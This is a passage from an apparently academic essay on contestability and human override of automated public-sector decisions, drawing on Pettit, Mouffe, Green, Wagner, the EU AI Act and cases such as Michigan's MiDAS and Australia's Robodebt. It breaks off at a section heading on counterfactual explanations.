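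In the public sector, either a single decision or the whole system may need to be reversed. A decision can be easy to undo, as with a parking fine, or nearly impossible, as when a family has lost its home by the time the benefit is restored. The system becomes harder to undo as the operator signs contracts, dismisses the staff who used to do the work and asks for legislation that assumes the software exists. In a more recent Delft thesis, *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman (2025) calls this process entrenchment. He warns that people who cannot contest an entrenched technology may come to accept it as they accept cars, and stop thinking of it as open to debate. His remedies include limiting the number of users and building contestability into the system's lifecycle.

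All this supports a lasting ability to correct mistakes, but it doesn't by itself give decision subjects any part in correcting them. A city could follow Collingridge's advice with auditors, random checks and a contract it can end at a month's notice. Complaints from the public would be one source of information among several.

### Mouffe and Pettit on dispute

Alfrink bases the political part of his argument on agonistic pluralism, a theory of democracy that he takes largely from the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe. Agonists hold that a diversity of values is good and doesn't need to be resolved, and that conflict is a permanent part of social life and can be productive. Mouffe opposes theories that make consensus the aim of democracy, because an apparent consensus tends to hide those who lost. She argues that democratic institutions should instead turn enemies into adversaries,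 who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

Applied to AI, this means that people can disagree about a system even when it is working properly. Amsterdam's holiday-rental model affects neighbours who want quiet, owners who want income and tenants who need somewhere to live. No choice of inputs will satisfy all of them, and more data will not show which of them is right. Alfrink and his co-authors conclude that the parties need to agree on how to handle their disagreements, but not on every part of the system. They worry that developers will use these procedures to excuse careless work, so they would require developers to account for the decisions that led to a dispute.

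Agonism, which treats conflict as lasting and productive, suits disputes about a system's purpose and design. It is less helpful to somebody like the driver outside the pharmacy, who wants a fine cancelled. It also provides little basis for judging which outcomes are unacceptable, however lively the debate that led to them. Alfrink recognises a version of this problem. He worries that participatory AI development could become arbitrary, and he thinks the account of autonomy can supply the limits it needs.

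The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of democracy offers a rival foundation. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, an idea that Rubel and colleagues build into their account of autonomy. In his view, public power dominates people if nothing forces those who hold it to take people's interests and opinions into account. Consent can't prevent this domination, because hardly anyone has consented to the laws and offices they live under. Pettit argues instead that people's ability to contest public decisions effectively keeps those decisions from being arbitrary.

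Pettit sets three conditions for contestability. Public bodies must decide for reasons that people can examine and dispute. People need a channel for objections. There must also be a forum that considers objections properly and can act on them. A city that refuses to hear from drivers does not provide the channel. Houston's school district had no adequate forum, since teachers could complain but could not get a wrong score corrected. Pettit does not give anyone a veto, because he thinks people can lose a dispute without being dominated, provided an impartial body took their objection seriously.

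Pettit's theory supplies the argument from power that Alfrink's premises leave out. It explains why the decision subject, and not just any human, must be able to start a dispute, and why an operator that happens to decide well still owes an answer, so it is the better foundation for contesting single decisions. But Pettit accepts moving many disputes from politics to tribunals and similar bodies, where people argue from reasons they are supposed to share. Mouffe would reply that the parties often disagree about exactly those reasons, which is a good objection when the question is whether a city should score its residents at all.

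### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the law should not give people a general right to have a human decide about them. He focuses on state decisions that give individuals benefits or subject them to coercion. He finds that none of four possible justifications supports a general right: humans might be more accurate across the whole population; individuals have an interest in taking part and offering reasons; machine decisions might lack individual consideration or reasoned judgment; and they might have harmful wider effects, especially on the distribution of social power.

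Huq also thinks the line between human and machine decisions is blurrier than it looks. People design and implement every machine-learning system, so he sees the dispute as being about when humans are involved. He would base limits on what the technology can do, barring the state from using machines where there is no suitable quantity for them to predict or where the decision requires moral judgment. For other decisions, people should have an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would include requirements of due process, privacy and equality.

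A model is well calibrated in the ordinary statistical sense if events it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. Huq's right covers more than this, and in many cases it would help people more than a hurried review by a tired official. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 responded to community pressure by replacing a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes with human decisions. Residents gained control, but the city's hit rate became far lower and more digging was wasted.

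But contestability does not require a human to make the original decision, since an operator could issue all its decisions by machine and still answer every objection properly. Huq's right would depend on some form of dispute, because courts can enforce it only if somebody claims that the operator has violated it. A driver cannot tell from one fine whether the system is well calibrated, and would need figures for the whole system and probably an organisation to analyse them.

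It is also not always clear beforehand which decisions require moral judgment. Whether a driver paid for parking is usually a factual question, but the case can require moral judgment if the driver didn't pay because a passenger fainted. Someone has to be able to point out such exceptions, and the person involved is usually the first to know.

Huq's argument does succeed against the view that a decision is better simply because a human made it. Lyons and colleagues found a good deal of this view in the responses to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, and borrow the term "humanity-fetishism" for it. Only a few submissions mentioned that human reviewers can be biased or tired and cannot keep up with large numbers of cases.

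### Officials who dominate

An official who can change a system's decision has power over the person it concerns. If the official can use that power at will, human control makes people depend on the official's favour. A claimant might reasonably prefer to leave the decision to the machine, because gratitude does not affect its output. In Pettit's terms, the claimant depends on a master who may or may not be kind.

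This is a serious objection to the general demand that humans be able to intervene, but a much weaker one to contestability, because the official's decisions can be open to dispute too. An official who has to record reasons and defend them to someone independent has discretion but not arbitrary power. In a submission to the Australian consultation, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller similarly argued that the rights to explanation and human review should apply whenever a body has used AI to help make a decision, even if a human made the final one.

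The reviewer could also abuse the power to review, and so could the reviewer's superior. No procedure rules this out, but it becomes less of a problem as reviewers become more independent of the operator and have less to gain from agreeing with it. The objection therefore supports an independent forum and counts strongly against a procedure in which inspectors can grant favours but nobody can demand a reason.

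Alfrink values officials' discretion because it makes human and machine decisions more responsive to people's situations. As a check on that discretion, his framework follows Almada in recommending that operators compare the results of human intervention with those of the automated procedure, since intervention can be biased and lead to worse outcomes.

### Accuracy, legitimacy or autonomy

Perhaps contestability matters because it corrects errors or makes government more acceptable, and has little to do with autonomy. The Australian consultation shows how unsettled the question is. In 2019, the government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, including contestability. According to Lyons and colleagues, this was the first AI ethics framework to treat contestability as a core principle in its own right. Of the 116 published submissions, 65 used terms such as "contest", "appeal" or "redress",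 and the researchers sorted their contents into themes.

Many submissions accepted contestability as an end in itself, though most gave no reason. A couple described it as a fundamental democratic right. Many others saw it as a means to something else. A group at Monash University thought that without it, failing AI systems could go undetected for long periods, which is a point about accuracy. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University thought it mattered only as far as it contributed to accountability. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, came closest to Alfrink's view, describing contestability and redress as opportunities for people to exercise their autonomy.

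The submissions came mostly from academics and the private sector, and Lyons and colleagues caution that they do not represent the general public. They are evidence that organisations with an interest in AI disagree about what contestability is for, but they cannot settle the question. The answer matters in practice because, as the researchers note, an operator that treats contestability as a means may replace it with something else that serves the same end. If the end is transparency, for example, the operator may offer an explanation but no way to object.

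If accuracy were the only aim, it would often be sensible to replace contestation with random audits. People with little time, money or knowledge are less likely to contest a decision, so random audits give a less distorted picture of where the errors are than complaints do.

Individual disputes failed to correct Australia's Robodebt scheme. The government had to prove that a debt existed, but its letters pressed recipients to prove that it did not. A tribunal overturned some of the debts because of systemic problems, yet the government kept using the system. It conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action. Lyons and colleagues conclude that contestability should be the last line of defence, citing the AI Now Institute's finding that governments have used the existence of appeals "to resist oversight and reform".

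Under the definition Alfrink uses, an organisation is legitimate if people generally perceive its actions as appropriate under their norms and values. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* mentions user studies in which contestability affected how fair people thought AI was. An operator that cares only about perceptions could therefore put up a complaints form and ignore the complaints. Alfrink warns against this in his framework, saying contestability should not become merely a way for people to complain about their plight. He also agrees with Rubel and colleagues that citizens can legitimate a policy only if they have enough agency to form their own beliefs about it. On that view, an operator cannot obtain legitimacy while ignoring autonomy.

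Suppose a holiday-rental model is never wrong and most residents think it is fair. Objections would then not be needed for accuracy or perceived legitimacy, but a resident could still ask what entitles the city to use her family composition. She has an interest in being able to demand an answer, even if the score is correct and her objection fails. The argument from autonomy adds this interest to the case for contestability. It doesn't show that disputes are a good way to find errors, and an operator that relies on them for that is likely to miss most errors.

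### Too individual and too universal

In 2025, Alfrink criticized common approaches to autonomy in AI as too individual and too universal, a criticism that also applies to his own earlier argument. He also argues that ideas about autonomy change with technology. If people get used to calling computers autonomous, they may change their minds about what human autonomy requires. Designers therefore cannot simply derive the right features from an abstract norm and must involve people in working out what autonomy requires in their situation. Finally, he objects that the majority's norms can dominate this discussion, and he would like designers to consider a range of "autonomies".

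He proposes seven preliminary principles. Three concern the design process: thinking about how AI changes the understanding of autonomy, examining the actual effects of particular systems, and letting the people involved negotiate their expectations. The other four concern features of the system: human override, information about how it operates, interfaces that do not manipulate, and support for collective autonomy.

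The criticism of individualism is largely right about the numbered argument, whose premises concern people one at a time. Someone who disputes a single fine will rarely discover that the system treats a whole district badly. But contestability can accommodate this criticism, and Alfrink's earlier work already recommends that groups be able to object together and that operators examine individual disputes for signs of systemic faults. Replacing individual disputes with collective ones would be a mistake, because a residents' association may have good reasons not to take up the case of an unpopular neighbour, who would then have nobody to turn to. A weakness of the seven principles is that they do not mention any procedure for objecting to a decision.

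The criticism of universalism is weaker against the argument's conclusion than against particular designs. The idea that a public body should answer the people it decides about assumes very little about how they want to live. Requiring a written objection within six weeks assumes more, because it suits people who read official letters with confidence and do not fear that objecting will draw the authorities' attention. For a recent refugee, a conversation with a trusted organisation might be the only channel that works. Designers have to find out from the people concerned which channels suit them, as Alfrink argues, but the operator owes those people an answer whatever the channel.

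### A framework of features and practices

Alfrink and his co-authors have tried to turn the principle into something developers can use. They searched for journal articles and conference papers from 2016 to 2021 on contestability, AI and design, then followed up citations. They screened 2,707 records, read 126 in full and kept 19. From these they extracted five features a system can have and six practices its developers can adopt. The system includes the people around the software, so training officials counts as much as changing code.

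The framework has a weak empirical basis. Most of the 19 papers are theoretical and not tied to a particular use of AI. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), in which the same group applied the framework to parking enforcement, states that nobody had yet validated it and that practitioners lacked examples to work from. Alfrink and his co-authors expect the framework to suit local government, where officials usually have time to intervene, but probably not autonomous weapons or shared control of vehicles.

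It also does not rank its elements. An operator could adopt ten of the eleven, leaving out only intervention requests, and have a well-tested, well-documented and closely supervised system whose decisions the people affected could not contest.

| Type | Element | What it involves | For whom or when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the software can do alone, such as a second, external system that flags disagreements for a human | Developers create them |
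| Feature | Interactive controls | Ways to correct or override an output or add missing context | Mainly officials, sometimes decision subjects |
| Feature | Explanations | Accounts of how a decision came about, with its legal and organisational context and a justification | Mainly decision subjects |
| Feature | Intervention requests | Accessible channels for objection, human review and an exchange of arguments | Decision subjects and their representatives |
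| Feature | Tools for scrutiny | Documentation and performance records for the system as a whole | Decision subjects and third parties |
| Practice | Ex-ante safeguards | Anticipating harm and making contestability a condition for accepting the system | Planning |
| Practice | Agonistic development | Continuing debate with affected people about how data and models represent them | Design and data collection |
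| Practice | Quality assurance during development | Feedback from those affected, tests for bias and trials in real settings | Building and testing |
| Practice | Quality assurance after deployment | Monitoring for unfair results and misuse, and learning from corrections and appeals | Operation |
| Practice | Risk mitigation | Teaching people how the system works and where it fails | All phases |
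| Practice | Third-party oversight | Audits, and trusted intermediaries who can inspect confidential material | All phases |

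## Officials who can override the system

In most public AI systems that make serious decisions about people, an official reviews the software's output before it takes effect. The output might be a risk score, a proposed payment or a possible match between two faces. The official considers it together with whatever else is in the file, then accepts, changes or rejects it. If the official rejects a mistaken output, the decision subject may never know about the mistake, as when an inspector in Amsterdam decides not to fine a courier.

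Lawmakers have trusted this arrangement heavily. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policy papers on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require that human involvement be "meaningful". The restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to get around. The best known is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and an operator can avoid it, at least on a literal reading, by adding an official who approves everything.

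### What an official needs in order to disagree

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term quasi-automation for systems in which a person takes part but only rubber-stamps what the software has produced. He proposes seven criteria for recognising them. Four concern whether the official is able to judge the case: enough time, suitable qualifications, access to all the relevant information, and support for demanding or distressing work. The other three are whether the official has the authority to change decisions and regularly does so, whether the system serves the official or the official has to adapt to it, and how much legal liability the official bears if something goes wrong.

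Officials often have too little time to review a system's recommendation. Wagner cites an estimate from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He doubts that guards would get much longer to assess a computer's recommendation. Twelve seconds might be enough for an Amsterdam parking inspector with four clear photographs, but nobody can check a family's childcare invoices that fast.

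Officials' authority to override a system can also be merely formal. Some police forces use software that combines passengers' booking records with social media data to pick out possible criminals for a search. Officers may in theory ignore a recommendation, but Wagner thinks this is highly unlikely in practice, partly because the forces use the searches to calibrate the software. Even a search that finds nothing helps the force assess its model, so an officer who skips one deprives the force of test data.

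Wagner treats heavy personal liability as a warning sign, because the operator may have put the official there mainly to take the blame. Liability might make officials check more carefully, but it can also discourage them from disagreeing with the system. An official who follows a wrong score can blame the score, but if she wrongly rejects one, she has to defend her own judgment. European aviation rules reduce this problem by not punishing staff for decisions that fit their training and experience, except in cases such as gross negligence. Public bodies could adopt the same rule for overrides.

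Some public bodies require officials to take extra steps to override a system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child neglect and abuse, requires staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless overrides, and Green lists it among the measures that deserve testing. But if officials can accept a score with one click and must complete these steps to reject it, tired officials will accept more scores. An operator could avoid this by asking officials for a short reason whether they accept or reject the score.

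Demanding that officials regularly disagree with the system is harder to defend. Officials have few reasons to disagree with a good system, and they could meet the demand by rejecting files at random. A better check would be to mix files with known errors into their ordinary workload, then count how many of those errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

### Meaningful human control

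The word "meaningful" came into these policies from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British campaign group that began circulating papers on it in 2013. The group's supporters argued that a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer tells him to does not really control the weapon. Many governments liked the phrase, partly because it did not commit them to a ban.

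*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018), the most influential philosophical account of such control, sets two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to people's moral reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury changes with temperature but not humidity. A benefits system tracks the right reasons if its decisions change when a family's entitlement changes, but not when only the parents' nationality does. The Dutch childcare benefit model failed this condition because a parent's nationality could change the score of an otherwise identical application.

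The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that this person must properly understand the system, technically and morally. The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring applications did not meet this requirement because nobody told them why a score was high, though someone who had built or commissioned the model might have met it.

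Neither condition requires an official to look at each case. If parking software detected that a van was unloading, and its designers understood when a fine would be unfair, the system could in principle meet both conditions without an inspector. A system can also fail both even when an official signs off on every decision. The account therefore explains what is wrong with rubber-stamping better than a rule that only requires a human to be present.

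The account is less helpful on whose reasons the system should track. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues themselves ask how to identify the relevant person in a given situation. If only the operator's reasons count, a tax administration that wants to be harsh could have full control of a harsh system. The account aims to ensure that somebody is morally responsible for what a system does, but a public body can be fully responsible for wronging people.

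To make the theory usable, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend that developers define the morally sensitive situations in which a system may operate, and keep it within them. For example, a benefits office could let software handle applications with complete records and refer any that involve a hospital stay or a recent divorce to an official. They also hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which agrees with Wagner on liability. But Calvert (2025) finds in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that the concept still gives practitioners too little explicit guidance, and that attempts to apply it have diverged.

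### Independent grounds for disagreement

Even officials with plenty of time and authority may have no independent information to check the output against. If the software flags an application as probably fraudulent, and the file contains only the data the software has already used, an official can do little more than guess whether the flag is correct.

Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025), in *Design for Operator Contestability*, argue that designers have a duty to help operators, here the officials who oversee a system, challenge its decisions. In their view, officials can answer for those decisions only if they can challenge them, which requires access to the relevant reasons and the authority and mental capacity to act on them. Designers should therefore provide what philosophers call defeaters, pieces of information that count against a conclusion. An undercutting defeater gives a reason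 to think the system is unreliable in this case, for example because its record of the applicant's income is two years old. A rebutting defeater is separate evidence that the output is wrong, such as an invoice from the daycare centre for exactly the amount a parent claimed.

An official who has an explanation of the score may know exactly how the model weighs ten facts about an applicant and still have no way of noticing that one of them is false.

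A second system can sometimes give officials the grounds they lack for an override. It assesses the same case with different data or a different method, and refers it to an official if the two results disagree. This helps only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. Two models trained on the same past investigations will probably miss the same things, and officials may take their agreement as confirmation. A second system also doesn't help if both systems use a fact that the operator ought to ignore, such as a resident's birth date.

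Language models create a new version of the problem because they can change what an official reads before deciding. The UK Home Office has tested a language model that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, but that 9% of them were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The Home Office removed the faulty summaries from the pilot.

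The model did not recommend a decision, so formally there was nothing to override. But if a summary leaves out the one sentence in which an applicant mentions a threat from the police, the caseworker cannot tell from the summary that anything is missing. The caseworker can go back to the transcript for independent information, but reading all of it takes up the time the summary was meant to save. A public body that uses such summaries should at least have people compare a random sample with the full transcripts and look for omissions as well as false statements.

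### When override makes decisions more accurate

A little algebra shows what officials have to achieve. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those errors that officials correct, and f the share of correct outputs that they spoil. Override then changes the share of correct decisions by:

gain = e·h − (1 − e)·f

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10% of them wrong. (All the numbers in these examples are invented.) If officials correct 40% of the errors but spoil 5% of the correct outputs, they fix 40 decisions and spoil 45, so accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points. If they spoil only 2% of the correct outputs, they spoil 18 decisions, and accuracy rises by 2.2 points. The officials are equally good at spotting errors in both cases, but in the first they change too many correct outputs.

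Override breaks even when f/h equals e/(1 − e), so officials have less room for mistakes as the system improves. If they still correct 40% of the wrong outputs (h), they can spoil up to 4.4% of the correct ones and still break even when the system is wrong 10% of the time, but only 0.8% when it is wrong 2% of the time. This is a problem for the usual argument for human oversight. Public bodies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, as Green points out, and then ask the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong.

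The formula can also be used to estimate the benefit of a second system that flags likely errors. Suppose it flags 60 of the 100 errors and 100 of the 900 correct outputs, and officials review only these 160 cases. At the original rates of 40% and 5%, they correct 24 errors and spoil 5 correct outputs, a gain of 1.9 points instead of a loss of 0.5. They also have about six times as long for each case. In practice the rates would change, since flagged cases may be harder and a flag may make officials suspicious, but it makes sense to direct their attention to where errors are common.

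However, counting every mistake equally can be misleading. Suppose the 40 corrections each spare a family a false accusation of fraud, while the 45 spoiled decisions each let an overpayment go unnoticed. Accuracy falls by half a point, but many people would still want to keep the officials. An operator should therefore report which mistakes its officials correct and which they introduce, as well as the net figure.

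### What experiments have found

Few public bodies publish their values of h and f. The best-known reason to expect a low h is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias can lead people to do nothing because the system gave no alert, or to act on wrong advice. Green reviews a large body of research on automation bias and concludes that training can reduce it but not eliminate it.

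He finds little support for the usual remedies either. In several studies, explanations did not help people use algorithmic predictions better, and some made people trust wrong recommendations more. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its errors. Risk scores can also affect people who do not simply follow them. In simulated sentencing or bail decisions, judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a score.

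Police officers have shown a similar tendency outside the laboratory. In London, officers using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green describes this as the first known case of its kind in the United States.

American judges frequently override a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which raises the number of people in jail before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Green calls these overrides detrimental, but this is hard to establish in an individual case because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The evidence on racial disparities is stronger because it comes from comparing defendants with the same score.

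*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands that tested whether people trust algorithms more than human experts. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in any of the studies, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants respectively.

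The second study did find selective adherence, meaning that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The civil servants did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made these officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may fade as officials forget the scandal, and it may not extend to countries that never had one.

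These results weaken the idea that officials are unable to resist a computer's advice. They do not refute the research on automation bias, because officials who trust algorithms only as much as human experts may still trust both too much.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight of biased systems in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory recommendations as the fair ones. This is a serious problem for any operator that relies on its staff to catch bias. Officials see one file at a time, and a single recommendation rarely looks discriminatory because the bias appears only when many cases are compared.

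*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a broader review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to bring gains where people alone outperformed the AI and losses where the AI alone did better, roughly as the formula would suggest.

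In Allegheny County, an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. In some experiments, results improved when people had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. This takes longer and reduces the savings that made the software attractive, but it ensures that officials have their own view to compare with the output.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

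A case from Michigan shows that human involvement may help a great deal but can also be inadequate. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a computer system whose tasks included checking benefit claims for fraud. People it accused could be told to repay the money, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

The state later reviewed the fraud decisions made up to August 2015. The software had decided 40,195 cases alone, and about 34,000 of them (85%) were false findings of fraud. Another 22,589 cases had some human involvement, and nearly 10,000 of them (44%) were false findings.

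The officials may not account for the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. If the groups were alike and the officials never changed a correct output to a wrong one, they corrected about 48% of the errors. That may be a respectable rate for tired employees with long queues, but the remaining 52% of errors would still have left claimants with a false finding of fraud.

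A positive gain shows that officials improve on the system alone, but it does not show that the system is good enough to use. At an error rate of 85%, for example, almost any intervention helps, so the formula gives a large positive gain for override, even though the sensible response is to switch the system off.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green goes further and argues that policies requiring human oversight are themselves harmful, because they make flawed systems look safe. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular output, which is what override provides.

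Green's main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision about Eric Loomis. The court had doubts about COMPAS, the risk tool used in Loomis's case, but allowed judges to use it as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that this makes no sense as a general policy, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and courts have no reason to use a score that may never do so.

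Oversight also lets those in charge promote a system while avoiding responsibility for it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the way the police had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The detective could have done better work, but he had not decided to buy a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

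Green proposes that agencies should have to justify a high-stakes algorithm in two stages before they may use it. In the first, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the system is. For the rest, whether the algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software can do most of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

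The agency must also show that its officials can provide the oversight it expects of them. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it.

Amsterdam's holiday-rental model would have trouble with the first stage of Green's proposal. A decision to investigate a household takes at least some discretion, and the gaps in the city's training data make it hard to show that the scores are reliable for everyone. Until the city had better evidence, civil servants would choose, without a score, which reports to investigate.

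One objection to the proposal is that an agency has to prove that officials decide better with an algorithm, but not that they decide well without one. If the existing procedure is slow and biased, a strict burden of proof protects it. Green answers that agencies can reject an algorithm and still reform in other ways. That is true, but they may not do so. A fair test would measure the present procedure by the same standards, including how it treats different groups.

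His claim that even effective oversight would be harmful, because it would make a system harder to argue against, is too broad, since any real improvement makes a system easier to defend. If officials did catch a system's errors, it would deserve some of the extra support. The argument does work for systems that are wrong however well they function, such as surveillance that nobody should carry out. Those systems should be prohibited regardless of the quality of the oversight.

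A small municipality cannot afford two rounds of experiments for each product it buys. Several municipalities could share the results, although officials' responses to a system also depend on local working conditions. None of these replies justifies the assumption that Green criticizes. An operator that cites its officials' oversight as a reason to trust a system should have evidence that the officials catch the system's mistakes.

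### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law still relies on human oversight. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, examined EU policy papers on AI and found that they left out earlier research showing that people supervise automation badly. She also warned that writing human oversight into law makes it harder to question whether it works.

Four years later the EU adopted the AI Act. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Providers, the companies or bodies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote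 biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 separately requires whoever uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover much of Wagner's list, but they set no minimum time for a decision and do not protect an official who disagrees with the system and turns out to be wrong.

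Green complained about the larger gap: telling officials about automation bias does not remove it, and the articles do not require anyone to measure how many errors officials catch or how many correct outputs they wrongly change. Regulators or courts could read "effectively" strictly enough to require such measurement. If they don't, an operator could comply by providing a good manual and a training course.

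The Act also excludes some of the systems that concern people most. Software that only carries out rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act, so a scheme like Australia's Robodebt, which used simple averaging, would probably not be covered.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The listed uses include decisions about benefits, so people who apply for benefits in the EU cannot rely on Article 14 until December 2027, although the GDPR still restricts decisions that software makes alone.

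### What override does for the decision subject

Besides improving accuracy, an official's power to override the system can serve a person's autonomy. Most importantly, the person does not have to do anything. When an official steps in to save a claimant's payment, the claimant does not need to understand a letter, meet a deadline or find the courage to complain. This matters most to people who would never object, and it matters more the harder the harm is to undo.

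An official can also consider the particulars of someone's situation. Green accepts that doing justice to individuals takes human judgment when a decision involves ethical and contextual questions. Koulu is as sceptical about human oversight as Green, but still sees a connection between human agency and the legitimacy of legal decisions. The formula cannot represent this because it is based on the assumption that each case has a correct answer, which officials either find or miss. There may be no correct answer to whether a parent who missed a deadline during a divorce deserves an exception, and the parent can reasonably want a person to think about it.

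But an official who doesn't know about the divorce can't help the parent any more than the parking inspector could help the driver outside the pharmacy. For errors of this kind, h is close to zero unless the official contacts the parent before deciding. Phoning everyone would be too slow for parking fines, but it is feasible for the much smaller number of decisions that could take away a family's income.

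The power to override also gives people little protection against a system that works as its operator intended. An Amsterdam civil servant can disregard a score based partly on a resident's family composition and spare that resident an inspection, but cannot remove family composition from the model, so the next resident is scored in the same way.

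## What a person must be told in order to object

An Amsterdam resident can't object to a model's use of her family composition if she doesn't know that a model has scored her. To object to a decision, a person needs five things, roughly in this order:

1. Notice that the operator has made a decision about them and that a system took part in it.
2. The data about them that the system used.
3. An explanation of how the decision came about.
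4. A justification of why the operator thinks it is right.
5. The route for objecting, meaning whom to contact, by when and with what evidence.

Without notice, a person has no reason to ask for the rest. Incomplete notice can also mislead. Someone who learns that her benefit has stopped, but not that software stopped it, may assume that an official read her file and didn't believe her. She may write a letter defending her honesty when the cause was a wrong date in a database.

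A person who has the data behind a decision can find errors in them, such as a wrong date. Even if all the data are correct, she needs an explanation to know which of them led to the decision. Without a justification, she can dispute the facts but has little basis for arguing that the office applied the wrong rule or overlooked an exception. If nobody tells her how to object, she may miss the deadline even if she has a strong case.

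A person who has only notice and a route can write and ask for the other three. But if the time limit for objecting keeps running while she waits for an answer, she may have to object before she knows what she is objecting to. An operator that provides information only on request should therefore suspend the time limit until it replies.

### One parking fine, two notices

Suppose a city fines the driver who stopped outside a pharmacy because her passenger felt faint. Here is an invented notice that gives her a technical account:

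> Plate reading 14:02:11, confidence 0.97. Payment register 14:07:11: no match. Permit register: no match. Inspector review: 4 images, exception code 0. Result: fine.

This explains how the fine came about, and all of it may be true. An engineer could use the confidence figure to look for faults in the plate reader. But the driver doesn't know what exception code 0 means, or whether there is a code for medical emergencies. The following notice gives her something to argue with:

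> We fined you because your car was in a paid parking space at 14:02 and we had found no payment or permit for it by 14:07. The parking rules require drivers to pay unless they are loading goods or dealing with a medical emergency. Our inspector saw no sign of either in four photographs. Our website shows the photographs and the number plate we read. If we have made a mistake, or you had another good reason to stop, you have six weeks to tell us and send any evidence. The city's parking department is responsible for this decision.

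The driver now knows that a medical emergency counts as an exception, and can send the pharmacy receipt. Another driver, who stopped to help a lost child, can argue that the exceptions are too narrow. The notice leaves out the confidence figure, which neither driver needs. Alfrink notes that a justification does not require full transparency about the system if it gives the decision, the grounds for it and who is responsible for it.

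A readable justification can still be false. An operator could give a sensible reason for a decision that its software made on other grounds, and readers may not notice. Alfrink cites evidence that even untruthful explanations can increase people's trust in a system, so whether recipients find a notice convincing is a poor test of it. The operator should check that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the result.

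### Counterfactual explanations

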